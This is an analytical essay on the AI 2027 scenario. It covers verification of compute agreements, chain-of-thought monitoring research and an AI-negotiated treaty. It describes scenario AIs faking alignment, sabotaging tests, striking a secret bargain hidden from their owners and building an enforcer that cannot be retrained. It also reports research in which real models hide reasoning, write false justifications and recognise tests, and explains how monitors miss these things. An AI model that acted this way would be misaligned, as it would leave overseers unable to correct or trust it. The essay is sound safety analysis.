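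*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. The workshop's participants disagreed about how far this is true. Some pointed out that people who favour racing usually argue that the other side would cheat, and that verification would directly address this concern. Others thought that governments currently want fast AI progress for its own sake and would not stop just because they could check on each other.

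Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections can reveal whether a country has broken a rule but cannot give it a reason to keep accepting the rule as power shifts. He also rejects the claim that such a system is "trustless", because each side still has to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors, and whoever settles disputes about evidence, and believe that the other will not use inspections to spy.

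Friedman is right that verification cannot create a bargain where none exists. Perfect inspections would have shown the Americans in the "Optimal China" game that China was keeping its promises, but would not have given them a reason to stop a race they expected to win. Verification matters most where both governments already prefer a mutual pause to a race and fear only that the other will cheat, because it then determines whether they reach a deal. At least one of the two governments is in that position in December 2027.

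### A crash programme that starts before the crisis

The AI Futures Project added a crash programme for verification to the story that became Plan A. It called the addition "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", after the 2020 American programme that paid for the development and manufacture of COVID-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

The dates in AI 2027 show why such a programme has to start well before any talks. Astral Codex Ten puts the technology for monitoring data centres one to two years away. If the White House in AI 2027 had started a crash programme when the warning about Agent-4 leaked in October 2027, the equipment would have been ready in October 2028 at the earliest, six months after Safer-4 became superintelligent. For the equipment to be ready for the talks in December 2027, work would have had to start between December 2025 and December 2026, when no government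 in the story was seriously considering a pause.

This is one of the more useful results of writing the scenario, because it replaces a vague wish for better inspections with a deadline. It also separates two decisions that people often treat as one, since a government can pay for the equipment without having decided to slow down.

*Preparing for Automated AI R&D*, from the American think tank Institute for Progress, recommends that the US government do much of this now. It proposes that a consortium of companies and CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI, develop prototypes, run shared testbeds and build one data centre whose operations outsiders could fully verify. It also recommends prize competitions, research programmes at two federal science agencies, and better ways for intelligence agencies to monitor foreign chips without anyone's cooperation. In July 2026, leading figures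 from the major AI developers asked the government to support tools for pacing frontier AI development.

The verification effort is still small. The workshop's organisers described a field short of people and money, and found almost no community of specialists in mainland China working on AI treaties. This gap is serious because Beijing is unlikely to rely on equipment that only Americans have designed and tried to break.

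Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own assessment rates core work on physical inspection, large-scale monitoring and protection against leaks as not started or not on track. Yet the scenario goes from early prototypes to near-complete monitoring of the world's AI chips in about three years. One to two years may be enough time to develop a working device but far too little to install it everywhere, particularly because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would all want something in return for cooperating.

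### How far a hidden project could get

Even if every verification measure works, some chips will stay hidden. Suppose a government conceals the 1.5% that investigators cannot trace. The world's total stock is about 67 times as large (100 ÷ 1.5), so a training run that would take three months using all the world's chips would take almost 17 years using only the hidden ones.

But better algorithms need less computing to reach the same result. If they improve threefold a year, the run needs a third as much computing after one year, a ninth after two, and a 67th after about 3.8, when the hidden chips can complete it in three months. The project would finish sooner if it started after two years and eight months. The run would then take 11 months and end before the 3.8 years are up.

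Comparing the project with every chip in the world also overstates its disadvantage, because no developer has them all. OpenBrain has 20% of the world's compute in October 2027. That is 13 times as much as a project with 1.5%, a gap that threefold annual progress would close in 2.4 years.

The AI Futures Project nevertheless calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage, according to Astral Codex Ten. The two timelines differ partly because the example covers the time hidden chips would need to repeat a training run that was possible at the start, while the decade covers research that nobody has done yet.

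The largest difference is how fast the hidden project's algorithms improve. Threefold annual progress comes from an open field with enormous numbers of chips for experiments. A hidden project has few chips, and it has less to copy if the agreement slows research elsewhere. The table shows how many years it takes for better algorithms to cancel out the shortage of chips.

| Hidden share of the world's compute | Disadvantage | Algorithms improve 3x a year | Algorithms improve 1.5x a year |
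|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 67-fold | 3.8 years | 10.4 years |
| 0.25% | 400-fold | 5.5 years | 14.8 years |
| 0.1% | 1,000-fold | 6.3 years | 17.0 years |

If algorithms improve 3x a year, cutting the hidden share of chips from 1.5% to 0.1% adds only two and a half years. Slowing algorithmic progress from 3x to 1.5x a year adds more than six years when the hidden share is largest. The estimate of a decade therefore depends more on controlling the flow of research than on finding the last few chips.

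The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in research compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% confidence range of 3.5 to 8. If every further tenfold cut had the same effect, a 67-fold cut would make it about 26 times slower. Research that would have taken one more year of racing would then take about 26 years, with a range of 10 to 44. The low end matches the published figure of a decade, but this calculation extends an estimate for a tenfold cut to a much larger one. The AI Futures Project also says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

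Their hidden project is also smaller than the one in the example. A reader of *Suggestions For Further Work* quotes the supplement on covert projects as estimating that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This 80% range assumes that China starts a year before the deal and that American officials carry out their side competently. The example's 1.5% is just above the top of this range. In the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents out of roughly 200 million, or 0.25%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* defines an H100-equivalent as the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

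A long delay also gives investigators more chances to discover a secret project. If they had a one-in-five chance each year, 43% of such projects would remain undetected after 3.8 years, but only 11% after ten.

Theft could undo much of this. A hidden project that stole a finished model would not need to train one, and a project with access to a lawful model could use distillation, training its own model on the other's answers. The AI Futures Project lists both among its open problems. Plan A also requires companies to publish their research so that no one gains a secret lead, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that open research could help covert projects. The AI Futures Project replies that lawful developers in the scenario improve their AIs mostly by adding chips, which a hidden project cannot copy, while the rules hold back progress in algorithms. This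 is a reasonable plan for a problem that the openness rule makes worse, but it depends heavily on regulators recognising which discoveries to discourage.

Growth in the lawful stock of chips also helps, by shrinking a hidden project's share. The *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI compute would grow 2.25-fold a year until the end of 2027. At that rate, a hoard that starts at 1.5% of the total and gains no new chips falls to 0.13% after three years, and Kokotajlo argues that smuggling could not keep pace. This protects against a hidden project overtaking the lawful ones, but the project could still reach a fixed level of danger, which depends only on its own chips.

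A late start would weaken the estimate most. Plan A's agreement begins about a year before AIs can take over the coding work in AI research, while the talks in AI 2027 come after that point. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 on a fifth of the world's compute, so a project with 1.5% of the world's compute could run about 22,500. The project would still be short of chips for experiments, but it would be unreasonable to expect it to need a decade. A verification system good enough for an early agreement could be far too weak for the one the two governments discuss in December 2027.

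### Cheap and scattered training

Sceptics doubt that controlling large data centres will work for long. As algorithms and chips improve, a model that now needs a data centre the size of a small city may eventually need only the equipment of a university laboratory. Astral Codex Ten concedes that agreements that do not rely on trust would then be impossible, because anyone could hide a few machines. The plan's defenders expect this to take decades and want to use that time. Some critics think the breakthrough is more likely to come from a researcher testing a new idea on a small model, in which case nobody can predict how long the controls will work.

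Developers might also split a training run among many small sites, but chips in different places exchange data slowly and spend much of their time waiting. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model, and it used advanced AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that using ordinary devices instead of AI chips to train one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. A government might conceivably commandeer that many, but not secretly.

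These figures describe the training methods and models of 2026. They support the claim that an agreement signed soon could ignore home computers, but they are weaker evidence about one that has to last until 2040. Plan A allows for this by proposing limits or redesigned consumer chips if production is on course to double from its present level, which Astral Codex Ten expects in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

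### The surveillance objection

Several critics of Plan A said that tracking every AI chip would create an Orwellian state or a "global panopticon". Astral Codex Ten replies that the rules apply to factories, large buyers and data centres. These would have to register, accept inspections, and get permission to resell chips, much as manufacturers and pharmacies do with controlled medicines such as Xanax. Drug controls annoy doctors and patients and sometimes cause shortages, but they have not put the rest of society under surveillance. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so hardly anyone has one at home.

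The same post acknowledges one real loss of freedom under Plan A, which from 2030 would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies would instead have to publish their methods, so that others with enough chips could build something similar. Alexander is less confident than the AI Futures Project that this would spread power as widely, because a less idealistic government could adopt the ban on open models without the duty to publish.

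The comparison with medicines works well for paperwork and inspections, but less well for Plan A's rule that the chips eventually carry software letting either the United States or China halt them at any time. Pharmacies don't have to give a rival government the power to close them. Anyone who stole or misused control of the chip software could shut down a large part of another country's economy.

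The reply also concerns chips, while the more intrusive methods are meant to find research that needs few chips. Registers of scientists, compulsory interviews and reliable lie detectors would put people under observation, and a government could use the same tools against its political opponents. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the dangers of lie detectors and wants them developed openly so that no single government or company controls them.

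## Trusting AI systems because their reasoning can be read

Inspectors could confirm that every data centre in a rival country runs only approved models without knowing whether those models are safe. A slowdown is supposed to give researchers time to find out. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has only a few months, so it needs to replace Agent-4 with a system that still does useful research and that people can check. Without the checks, it would have no reason to trust the replacement either.

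OpenBrain's solution is to read the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes in ordinary language before it answers or acts. If these steps reflect what the model is doing, a reader can spot a plan to deceive before the model carries it out.

### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

OpenBrain builds four models between October 2027 and April 2028, and its reasons for trusting them change along the way.

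| Model | Can people read its reasoning? | Does it have the intended goals? | Why the team trusts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | Yes | No | Somebody would notice if it plotted |
| Safer-2 | Yes | Yes | Its reasoning matches the goals OpenBrain wrote down |
| Safer-3 | No, but Safer-2 can | Yes | Safer-2's oversight and a safety case |
| Safer-4 | No | Yes | Tests and a safety case that AIs mostly wrote |

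In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain makes Safer-1 by going back to Agent-2's basic training and removing "neuralese", a memory in which later models store their thoughts as lists of numbers instead of words. The company does not reward the model for thoughts that look nice. Other software rewords the thoughts, which would scramble any code hidden in the phrasing. On large tasks, separate copies of the model make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

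Researchers then use Safer-1's readability to find a better training method. They try one method after another, read each resulting model's reasoning, and compare it with OpenBrain's written specification. They produce many misaligned models before they get Safer-2.

Safer-3 has a more advanced design, similar to Agent-4's, and people can no longer follow its reasoning. The researchers could follow Safer-2's reasoning themselves, but they have to rely on Safer-2 to understand Safer-3. They also have a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given way. They find this case good enough to let Safer-3 design a superintelligence.

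By April almost a million copies of Safer-4 are working at 40 times human speed. The alignment researchers cannot keep up, and they disagree about whether Safer-4 is aligned. If an earlier model had turned out badly, they could have read its reasoning, discarded the model and tried again. They have only one chance with a superintelligence, because a misaligned one could pass their tests and then stop them from correcting it.

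People in the race ending have very similar evidence to people in the slowdown ending. A few sceptics there complain that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases and that the cases aren't proofs, and others reply that nothing bad has happened so far. The sceptics are right in the race ending and would be wrong in the slowdown ending, but nobody in either could tell from the safety case alone which one they were in.

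OpenBrain intends to go on like this indefinitely, with each model overseeing a more capable successor, so small risks would add up. If each handover had a 5% chance of producing a misaligned model that nobody caught, the chance of ten in a row succeeding would be about 60%.

### Why readable reasoning might be enough

The case for using a model like Safer-1 depends on four premises:

1. The model does its important reasoning in words that people can read.
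2. Those words reflect what it is doing.
3. Training does not teach it to leave out or disguise what its overseers are looking for.
4. All of this remains true as models become more capable.

The premises only have to hold until a model is good enough at research to help solve alignment, which in the story happens at about the level of Agent-4.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described reading a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent as promising, but thought it would miss some misbehaviour and might stop working if developers changed how they built models. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, as well as Kokotajlo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They recommended using this monitoring in addition to other safety methods. OpenBrain relies on it much more heavily,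 giving readable reasoning more resources than any other approach and using it to judge the rest.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) draws on earlier work which found that models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. This is the most encouraging evidence for a slowdown, because a long campaign of sabotage is a hard task. A model that cannot plan one without writing out its reasoning has to plan it in text that people can read.

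However, models can do a growing amount of reasoning without writing out a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and so do models with certain design changes.

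OpenBrain's return to Agent-2's basic training would help with this, because an older base model should be able to do less reasoning without writing it down. But Safer-2 has to match what Agent-4 could do in October, and the researchers would need to know how much of that ability works without written steps. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) lists tests for this among the things researchers still have to develop. It also suggests training a second model to translate unreadable reasoning into text, which is close to what Safer-2 does for Safer-3.

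Companies may also choose to give up written reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, uses a looped Transformer, which runs text through the same layers of the network several times and so does more work before writing each word. Safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) did not necessarily think this had made Astra harder to monitor, but they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of the reasoning steps.

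### Written reasoning that misleads

In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions and checked whether the models mentioned the hints they had used. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

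Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later argued that this test is too strict, because a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half the explanations that failed the test counted as faithful by other measures. Leaving out a single hint is also much easier than leaving out a complicated plan. The experiments therefore don't refute the second premise, but they do show that a chain of thought can't be treated as a full record of why a model acted.

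An overseer may not need a full record. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reported that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. The paper behind it, *Monitoring monitorability*, scores a monitor by multiplying the share of bad behaviour it catches by the share of good behaviour it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero. The penalty for false alarms matters in a slowdown because OpenBrain had ignored its first AI lie detectors for raising too many of them.

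A later test by the UK AI Security Institute points the other way. The institute had GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, review records of a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra had broken the rules. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation does not explain the difference or give the number of records, so this single result does not establish a general rate. Research presented at a machine-learning conference the same year found cases where reading the reasoning did expose problems that the actions alone had not. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong.

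A monitor can miss some violations and still catch a misaligned model that keeps trying. If its mistakes are independent, a monitor with a 19% miss rate would miss three violations in a row less than 1% of the time, and one with a 51% miss rate about 13% of the time. But the British institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, in which case a violation that escapes once could escape every time. OpenBrain has this problem when Safer-2 oversees Safer-3, which Safer-2 helped to build. Safer-2 also has a harder task than the monitor in the British test, which was newer than the model it watched.

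### What training rewards

The usual defence against concealment is to avoid training on the reasoning directly. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, explains that if developers reward only the results of a model's reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad ideas in that reasoning. This is partly why OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users. If people could see it, the company would face pressure to make it presentable.

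Pachocki says this separation is becoming hard to maintain. Models now talk to people and other AIs and use tools while they reason, and developers have to supervise many of those exchanges. He also describes how a model that starts with well-meaning thoughts can learn to distort them to justify whatever achieves a very hard goal. Someone reading its reasoning would then see good intentions that no longer guide its actions.

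OpenBrain's search for Safer-2 has a further weakness. The team never rewards a model for nice thoughts, but it keeps only the training methods that produce them. This selects for methods that work, and also for methods whose failures don't show in the model's reasoning.

Reading has to be very reliable when most attempts to train an aligned model fail, as they do in the story. Suppose that one training method in twenty produces an aligned model, and that readers always approve aligned models. If they also approve 1% of misaligned models, 84% of the models they approve are aligned. If they approve 19% of misaligned models, only 22% are. The 19% is the miss rate from the British test, which measured violations and not misaligned models, so this example is only an illustration.

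Training can also make reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its own output. Nobody has to label thoughts as good or bad, and because training involves no monitor, the model does not learn to satisfy one. The method improved all three models the researchers tried it on, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors for different reasons. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. These results are encouraging for a company in OpenBrain's position, which wants to repair a model quickly. However, these were test cases that the researchers had prepared, not capable models with goals of their own to protect.

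### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

In March 2026 the evidence looked favourable. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether models could change how they reason when told to, for example by answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning. A model that can't do this would also struggle to hide a plan. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. An earlier model, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times.

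Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its reasoning and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. The news site Forkast reports control scores of 16.1% for Sol and 60.9% for Astra. These may not be comparable with the March figure, which applied to long reasoning, but the rise from Sol to Astra is very large. OpenAI's fuller documentation, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

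OpenAI gave several reasons not to overinterpret these results. Most of the worrying ones came from tests in which researchers instructed Astra to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 real coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent text, and thought the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

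These are better reasons for using Astra than for using Safer-1. OpenBrain knows that Safer-1 has the wrong goals, so the relevant tests are those in which a model is trying to evade its overseers. Limiting it to tasks that need little reasoning may not help much either, since Kokotajlo and colleagues suspect that an AI might need very little sabotage to get the successor it wants. *Astra is hard to monitor* also quotes a passage from the documentation saying that OpenAI's standard evaluations found less incriminating information in Astra's reasoning too, so the decline was not confined to models under instruction.

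OpenBrain's defences also target hidden codes, which are a somewhat different problem from thoughts that a model never writes down. Software that rewords a model's written thoughts can destroy a hidden code, but it cannot restore thoughts the model left out.

The decline seems to be part of a trend. In its November study, OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent. It based this on two indirect measures that it called imperfect: how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control one. The causes are not settled. The March research found that one common kind of reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards for correct answers, made reasoning more than ten times harder for models to control, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can make it easier to control. GPT-6.2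 Astra then evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests, according to documentation that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He notes that monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, but he does not expect that to last.

The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. OpenAI says it is still trying to build an automated AI researcher, and the method it would use to check one is already becoming less reliable. This decline may not be permanent. Pachocki hopes to improve readability by better understanding how different training goals interact, and to combine it with monitors that examine the network's internal activity. But a government or company that plans a slowdown around readable AI can't assume such AI will be available when needed. The planner might have to keep an older design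 working, as OpenBrain does with Agent-2, and accept the loss of speed.

### Tests that models recognise

Once people can't read a model's reasoning, they have to judge the model mostly by its behavior, which works only if it behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) says researchers found that Astra detected it was being tested about half the time, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading. She adds that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

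Exame reports that in an OpenAI study of six models, the models wrote that they suspected they were being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one particular test, depending on the model. In the real coding sessions that OpenAI analysed, the range was 4.6% to 23.5%. These figures would miss any suspicions that a model did not write down.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models which often reasoned about what a test was looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI thinks a model's guess about what a test measures may help explain this. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models.

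A slowdown needs more than a comparison between models, because OpenBrain's team could learn from such tests that Safer-4 behaves better than Safer-3 and still not know whether it would behave well with control of an army. Pachocki says that future AIs must keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them, and a test that the model recognises cannot show this. More capable models are better at spotting inconsistencies in an artificial setting, so an environment that looked realistic to one model may, according to OpenAI, be obviously artificial to the next. A human team could hardly build a convincing fake world for a superintelligence, which is one reason OpenBrain lets AIs write most of the tests.

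### Safety cases that AIs write

An AI can write a wrong safety case without lying. It might make the same mistake as the model it is assessing, or produce an argument too long for anyone to check. For this reason, Kokotajlo and colleagues have humans read the experiment reports and safety cases, argue about them and try to find a safe way forward. This is a real check on Safer-2, because people can compare its reasoning with the argument. But by the time of Safer-4, the AIs are tutoring the staff, so the people who are supposed to judge the argument depend on the AIs that wrote it to help them understand it.

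Outsiders could provide a second opinion if they had enough time and access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. Apollo will examine whether training rewarded subversion, whether testing can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable.

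OpenBrain's committee would want these questions answered. If a similar team had started work when the committee voted in October 2027, it would have finished in February 2028. By then OpenBrain had moved from Safer-2 to Safer-3, and its next model was two months away. An assessment of a readable model would have been out of date when it was finished, and one that began with Safer-3 would have ended after Safer-4 existed. Outside review at this pace is compatible with a slowdown only if developers wait for the result.

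### What readable reasoning costs in a race

A rival that kept a model like Agent-4, which speeds up progress 70x, could make 140 months of ordinary progress in two months. With Safer-1, at 20x, the same progress would take seven months. Monitoring also uses computing power. OpenAI looks for signs of misbehaviour in every use of Astra outside the company that involves tools, and says this takes a significant amount of it.

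A competitor can avoid most of these drawbacks, as DeepCent does, by settling for a quick safety method and hoping that its tests would reveal a failure. OpenBrain could accept the drawbacks of readable reasoning only because it had taken over other companies' chips.

The same pressure exists between real companies. Rodriguez points out that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. According to Fortune, Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI didn't take its less readable design any further, "others might", and urged him to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

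On 22 November 2026 Pachocki made a similar proposal, under which developers would agree on limits, set partly by perplexity, and would not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he did not say what the first limit should be or when it might apply. Sam Altman supported the idea. He also wanted developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and look for flaws in their safety cases by the time anyone first uses them, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

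Under a common limit in AI 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent would both stop at about Safer-2, the last model whose reasoning people could read. The staff who begged for more time before going beyond Safer-4 would have had that time much earlier, when they could still have used it to check their work. This plan is stronger than OpenBrain's detour because nobody has to trust a safety case they can't follow just to keep up with a rival.

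Perplexity alone would be a poor way to set the limit because it reflects only one source of unwritten reasoning. The November study identified a model's design as another source, and a company could change that while staying below the limit. Pachocki allows for this by mentioning other measurements, though he does not specify them. He made the proposal in the same month that OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra, the first publicly released model to meet OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

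## A treaty negotiated and enforced by AI systems

OpenBrain and DeepCent never agree to stop at AI systems whose reasoning people can read, so by June 2028 both governments are negotiating on the advice of AIs whose reasoning no human can follow. American diplomats wear earpieces that carry advice from Safer-4, which OpenBrain trusts because of a safety case that AIs mostly wrote. The Chinese delegation has laptops connected to DeepCent's new model, DeepCent-2. These two systems work out the treaty that ends the race, and a third AI enforces it.

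### The dispute over DeepCent-2

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2 is only pretending to share its builders' goals. American diplomats pass on the warning and offer to prove it if China gives them the model's weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse. Their refusal is reasonable, since the weights are among China's most valuable secrets and the United States would gain from making the accusation even if it were false.

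The Americans then offer a series of tests, designed by Safer-4, that China can run in its own data centres. Chinese officials have older models build and run them, so that DeepCent-2 does not examine itself, and the results indicate that it is aligned. The discussion stalls after the Americans ask whether DeepCent-2 could have sabotaged the tests and how long it has effectively been in charge of security at those data centres.

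A pass under these conditions is very weak evidence that DeepCent-2 is aligned. If an official starts out 50% confident that it is, and an aligned model always passes while a misaligned one fakes a pass nine times out of ten, a pass raises that confidence to only about 53%. Tests on machines that DeepCent-2 had never touched would give stronger evidence, but China would have had to set those machines aside before it let the model run security. By June DeepCent-2 is also part of the Chinese military and advises the government, so a bad result would be very inconvenient for the officials who ordered the tests.

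### The bargain in July

DeepCent-2 then approaches Safer-4 without its owners' knowledge. It admits that it is completely misaligned, but in a form it could later deny, perhaps through hints in its public writing that only another superintelligence would understand. It wants to keep accumulating power, compute and certain kinds of information forever. It regards the Chinese population as an annoyance and asks what Safer-4 will offer it for betraying them. Safer-4 answers that its alignment training worked and that it is bargaining on behalf of the Americans.

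The two AIs divide the resources of outer space according to power. Safer-4 gets most of them because it and the United States are stronger, and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 cares little about what happens on Earth. In exchange for a few percent more of the resources in space, it would let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

Neither AI trusts the other to keep its word, so they design a system that will bind them both. They draft a public treaty, a decoy that gives each country practically everything it wants. They also plan an AI called Consensus-1 and chips that can run no other AI. Consensus-1's overriding purpose will be to enforce the treaty, whatever orders or retraining it receives later. Each country will replace its old chips with the new ones while international monitors confirm that the other is doing the same. The countries will install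 Consensus-1 to protect the peace, but it will also secretly enforce the AIs' private bargain over the division of space.

Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the public treaty. American officials would have trouble warning the Chinese even if they wanted to. They could take a lie detector test, but Beijing would not trust a detector built by American AIs, and DeepCent-2 might sabotage one built by Chinese AIs. Both governments sign, and in August the factories begin switching to the new chips.

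### What happens if one side cheats

Kokotajlo and colleagues explain the enforcement with an example. Suppose one side breaks the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips. Those chips run Consensus-1, which opposes the breach, so the violator has to fight 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's. If each side began with 100 units of compute, and compute alone decided the outcome, the violator would have 70 units against 130.

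In the story, however, OpenBrain had five times DeepCent's compute after the President gave it the other companies' chips. The table applies the same arithmetic to that ratio, with 500 units for the United States and 100 for China.

| Share of its chips the cheat has replaced | Equal sides | The United States cheats | China cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 against 110 | 450 against 150 | 90 against 510 |
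| 30% | 70 against 130 | 350 against 250 | 70 against 530 |
| 40% | 60 against 140 | 300 against 300 | 60 against 540 |
| 60% | 40 against 160 | 200 against 400 | 40 against 560 |

The United States could still cheat and expect to win after replacing 30% of its chips, and it loses that option only after replacing 40%. In October 2028 the new chips are still a minority of the total, so for the first few months the treaty restrains China much more than the United States. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest in a note that the governments could shorten this period by replacing the most important chips first. The United States could also replace its chips before China does at little risk, because China is outmatched at every stage.

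Once most chips run Consensus-1, the treaty would have two advantages over inspections. Inspectors who track chips worry about hidden data centres, but under this treaty each country's own infrastructure would be bound to search for them and expose them. The treaty also addresses Friedman's complaint that inspections give a country no reason to keep accepting a rule as power shifts, because a government that changed its mind would no longer control most of its own machines.

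All of this assumes that whoever controls the chips controls the country. If a government can still cut the power to its data centres, it can switch off the 30% of its chips that run Consensus-1 before it cheats. If the two sides started equal, it would then have 70 units against 100, rather than 70 against 130. An American government would have 350 against 100. Soldiers and weapons under human command don't run on the new chips. The threat of a civil war against a government's own infrastructure is therefore serious only if AIs already run the weapons, factories and communications and people can't easily take back control. This is roughly the situation in the scenario by mid-2028, when AIs direct the new factories and both armies are coming to trust their AIs more. A government that had been more careful about giving AIs control would get less protection from this kind of treaty.

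The promise is also credible only because Consensus-1's designers deliberately made sure that nobody can change it. If Consensus-1 has a flaw or the treaty contains a mistake, nobody can correct it, whereas OpenBrain could discard its failed attempts at Safer-2 and try again.

### The same treaty in the race ending

In the race ending, the arms buildup stops in 2029 in much the same way. The American and Chinese AIs propose a successor, also called Consensus-1, whose supposed goal is for both countries to flourish, and they design it and its hardware together. The United States ceremoniously replaces all the chips running Agent-5 while international monitors watch, and China follows a similar procedure. But both AIs are misaligned, and they have built Consensus-1 to pursue a compromise between their own goals. In mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

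| | Slowdown ending | Race ending | Could an inspector see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designs Consensus-1? | The two countries' AIs | The two countries' AIs | Yes |
| Do both countries replace their chips? | Yes, over several months | Yes | Yes |
| What does the public treaty promise? | Peace on terms both like | Peace and benefits for everyone | Yes |
| Do the AIs have a secret bargain? | Yes | Yes | No |
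| Does China's AI share its builders' goals? | No | No | No |
| Does America's AI share its builders' goals? | Yes | No | No |

An inspector visiting data centres could not tell the two endings apart. In the slowdown ending, inspectors are also certifying a decoy, and the Chinese government loses power as a result. Around 2030, without anyone having to break an inspection rule, its AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup removes it.

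In the slowdown ending, American officials have only Safer-4's word that the secret bargain was offered, because they can't read DeepCent-2's hints for themselves. Safer-4's disclosure makes their evidence look better than it is. A misaligned AI could also invent a secret bargain that favoured its owners, and the officials would be just as pleased to hear about it.

The useful evidence is in OpenBrain's older records, which an inspector counting chips would not see. Safer-4 descends from Safer-2, whose reasoning people could read, while Agent-5 came from Agent-4, which the company's own safety team had warned about. Someone who knew both histories would have good reason to trust Safer-4 more than Agent-5. The evidence is incomplete, since people could not read the reasoning of the two models that came after Safer-2, and it includes nothing about DeepCent-2.

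Monitoring of this kind can therefore confirm that both countries have installed the same software, on hardware that matches an agreed design, in the agreed proportions. A fingerprint can prove that the software is the exact file both governments approved, but not what it will do once it controls an army. The hardware check is also limited, because AIs designed the chips and people may not understand them well enough to rule out a hidden function. Counting is often enough in ordinary arms control because a missile has no goals of its own, but the AI systems being counted here will enforce the treaty and may have goals that inspectors can't detect.

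### Aligning an AI to a treaty

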